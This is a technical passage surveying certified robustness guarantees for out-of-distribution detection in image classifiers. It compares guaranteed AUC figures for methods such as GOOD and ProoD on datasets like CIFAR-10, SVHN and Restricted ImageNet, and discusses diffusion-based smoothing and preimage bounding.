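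Both papers report a guaranteed AUC, which is a lower bound on the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random foreign image when only the foreign image is changed, in the worst way the budget allows. The table shows AUCs multiplied by 100. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of animals.

| Method | Familiar / foreign images | ε | Accuracy | AUC without attack | Guaranteed AUC |
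|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| GOOD | MNIST / handwritten letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.01 | 77.2% | 91.5 | 19.7 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet / aircraft | 0.01 | 97.3% | 99.8 | 67.4 |

The guarantees are strong for telling house numbers from photographs and weak for most other pairs. Random scores have an AUC of 50 under any attack, so a guarantee below 50 has little practical use. Tighter verification would not help ProoD much, because attacks pushed its AUC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed value. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method gives a useful guarantee at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not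 Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors could not compete with adversarially trained ones at the larger budget of 8/255.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) covers ℓ2 changes by combining ProoD with randomized smoothing and a diffusion model that removes noise from the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the guaranteed ℓ2 AUC from 52.4 to 89.0, but the ℓ∞ figure stayed at about 59.5. The ℓ2 guarantee holds only with high probability, and computing it takes 10,000 noisy copies per image. If no class has a probability above one half, the method can't bound the confidence and sets the score to zero. An image unlike the training data then counts as detected, although nothing has been proved about the images around it.

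All these guarantees concern balls around chosen images that are unlike the training data. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) instead starts from the output and bounds the set of all inputs that a network accepts as familiar with at least 90% confidence. A tight bound would show how many inputs unlike the training data fall in that set, but the paper demonstrates this only on a toy problem with two clusters of points.
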